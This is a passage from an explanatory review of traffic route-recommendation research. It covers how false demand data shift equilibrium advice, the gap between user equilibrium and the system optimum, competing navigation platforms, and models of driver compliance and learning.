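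False demand reports have a similar effect. Suppose the true demand on the two roads is 1, but the app receives a report of 1.5. If each traveller has a negligible effect on travel times, the app solves 1 + 2x = 2.25 + 1.5 − x and sends x = 0.917, or 61% of the reported demand, to road A. If the real travellers follow this advice, road A takes 2.22 and road B takes 2.64. Their average travel time falls from 2.5 to 2.38, but travellers sent to B have no reason to follow the advice, because any one of them could save 0.42 by switching to A.

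*PRADA* derives the direction in which the computed equilibrium shifts when the input data change, assuming that travel times on roads increase with flow. If reported demand rises for one origin-destination pair and nothing else changes, the computed equilibrium travel time for that pair can't fall. If the data change only by giving one road a higher travel time at every flow, the computed equilibrium flow on that road can't rise. When several inputs change at once, only a combined sum of the effects has a guaranteed sign, and the flow on an individual road can rise or fall.

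In a Sioux Falls test with 40 real users, fictitious demand of just under 35 trips raised the real users' expected flow on one road from 12 to 20. Roads shared by all of a group's paths kept the same flow from that group, because changing the advice cannot move users off them.

*PRADA* tests two ways to dampen these shifts. If each user accepts the new advice with probability 0.5, the expected change halves. But if the false data persist for five rounds, only 3% of users would still have their old shares.

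The other method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new shares and the old ones. When the limit binds, the method multiplies each old share by a factor based on own marginal costs, so a path that the old advice never used stays at zero.

### The missing system optimum

In a small example from *PRADA*, wrong data lead to the best possible traffic pattern. Thirty users travel through a network in which two roads have a cost equal to a tenth of their flow, two have a constant cost of 2, and a connecting road has almost no cost. At the user equilibrium, ten users take each of the three paths, and everyone has a cost of 4, for a total of 120. If the app's data wrongly show congestion on the connecting road, the app divides the users evenly between the two outer paths, and the total falls to 105, the lowest possible. A user who knew the connecting road was clear could take it and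 reduce their own cost from 3.5 to 3.

Yang and colleagues don't compute such a minimum for either test network. They promise "optimal total travel time costs" in their abstract, but their simulations show only that equilibrium advice does better than the alternatives they tested. The totals also leave out the other drivers, who make up two thirds of the traffic on the Sioux Falls network, so the effect on the whole network is unknown.

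Wang and Anastasopoulos do include this baseline in their study of competing navigation platforms. Each platform minimises its own users' total travel time, but users ignore its advice if they expect to save more than a tolerance ε by taking another path. On a network with the same layout, a total demand of 1 and constant costs of 0.75, the lowest possible average cost is 1.25 and the user equilibrium costs 1.5. With ε = 0.05, the average cost is about 1.43, and a single platform serving everyone could not lower it.

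If users follow whatever advice they are given, two equal platforms reach 1.25, four reach 1.32 and eight reach 1.39. These are splittable Nash equilibria, because each platform divides its users among paths as a fleet would. The same calculation for 60 equal users gives 1.48, almost 19% above the optimum. A correctly computed equilibrium can therefore still leave room for a large improvement, although drivers would have to accept slower paths to achieve it.

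### Whether drivers follow the advice

All users in Yang and colleagues' simulations follow the advice. Yang and colleagues defend this assumption with incentive compatibility, but their definition compares whole lists of probabilities before the app draws a path. A driver whose app has drawn road B only wants to know whether A is faster. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, both roads have the same expected travel time, so the driver has no reason to ignore the advice. At the splittable equilibrium for two users, however, A is faster by 0.333. With 60 users, the difference is at most around 1% of the travel time, which few drivers would notice.

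Other researchers model compliance explicitly. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) treats a recommendation as one factor in how drivers choose routes as they learn over repeated trips. In *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025), a driver's trust changes after each trip, depending on its outcome and what the outcome of the alternative would have been. The system estimates this trust before giving new advice, and in simulations its estimates became accurate after enough trips.

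*Preference-Centric Route Recommendation* (Yang, Pan and Zhu, 2025) drops the assumption that users choose paths by travel time alone. Its app samples two paths, the user picks one, and the app learns from the choice. Road flows now come from the paths users take, which removes the error from expected flows. The method guarantees that a user's average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3) over T rounds. Regret measures how often users would prefer another path in pairwise comparisons, so a low value doesn't show that travel times are close to a user equilibrium.

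The guarantee also tightens slowly. For a user with four paths, the bound on average regret takes about 150,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, on a scale where no path can score above 1. In simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 users, regret grew at roughly the theoretical rate. The simulated users chose between two paths with probabilities based on travel time, and 45% of the time they would pick a path that takes 20% longer than the other.
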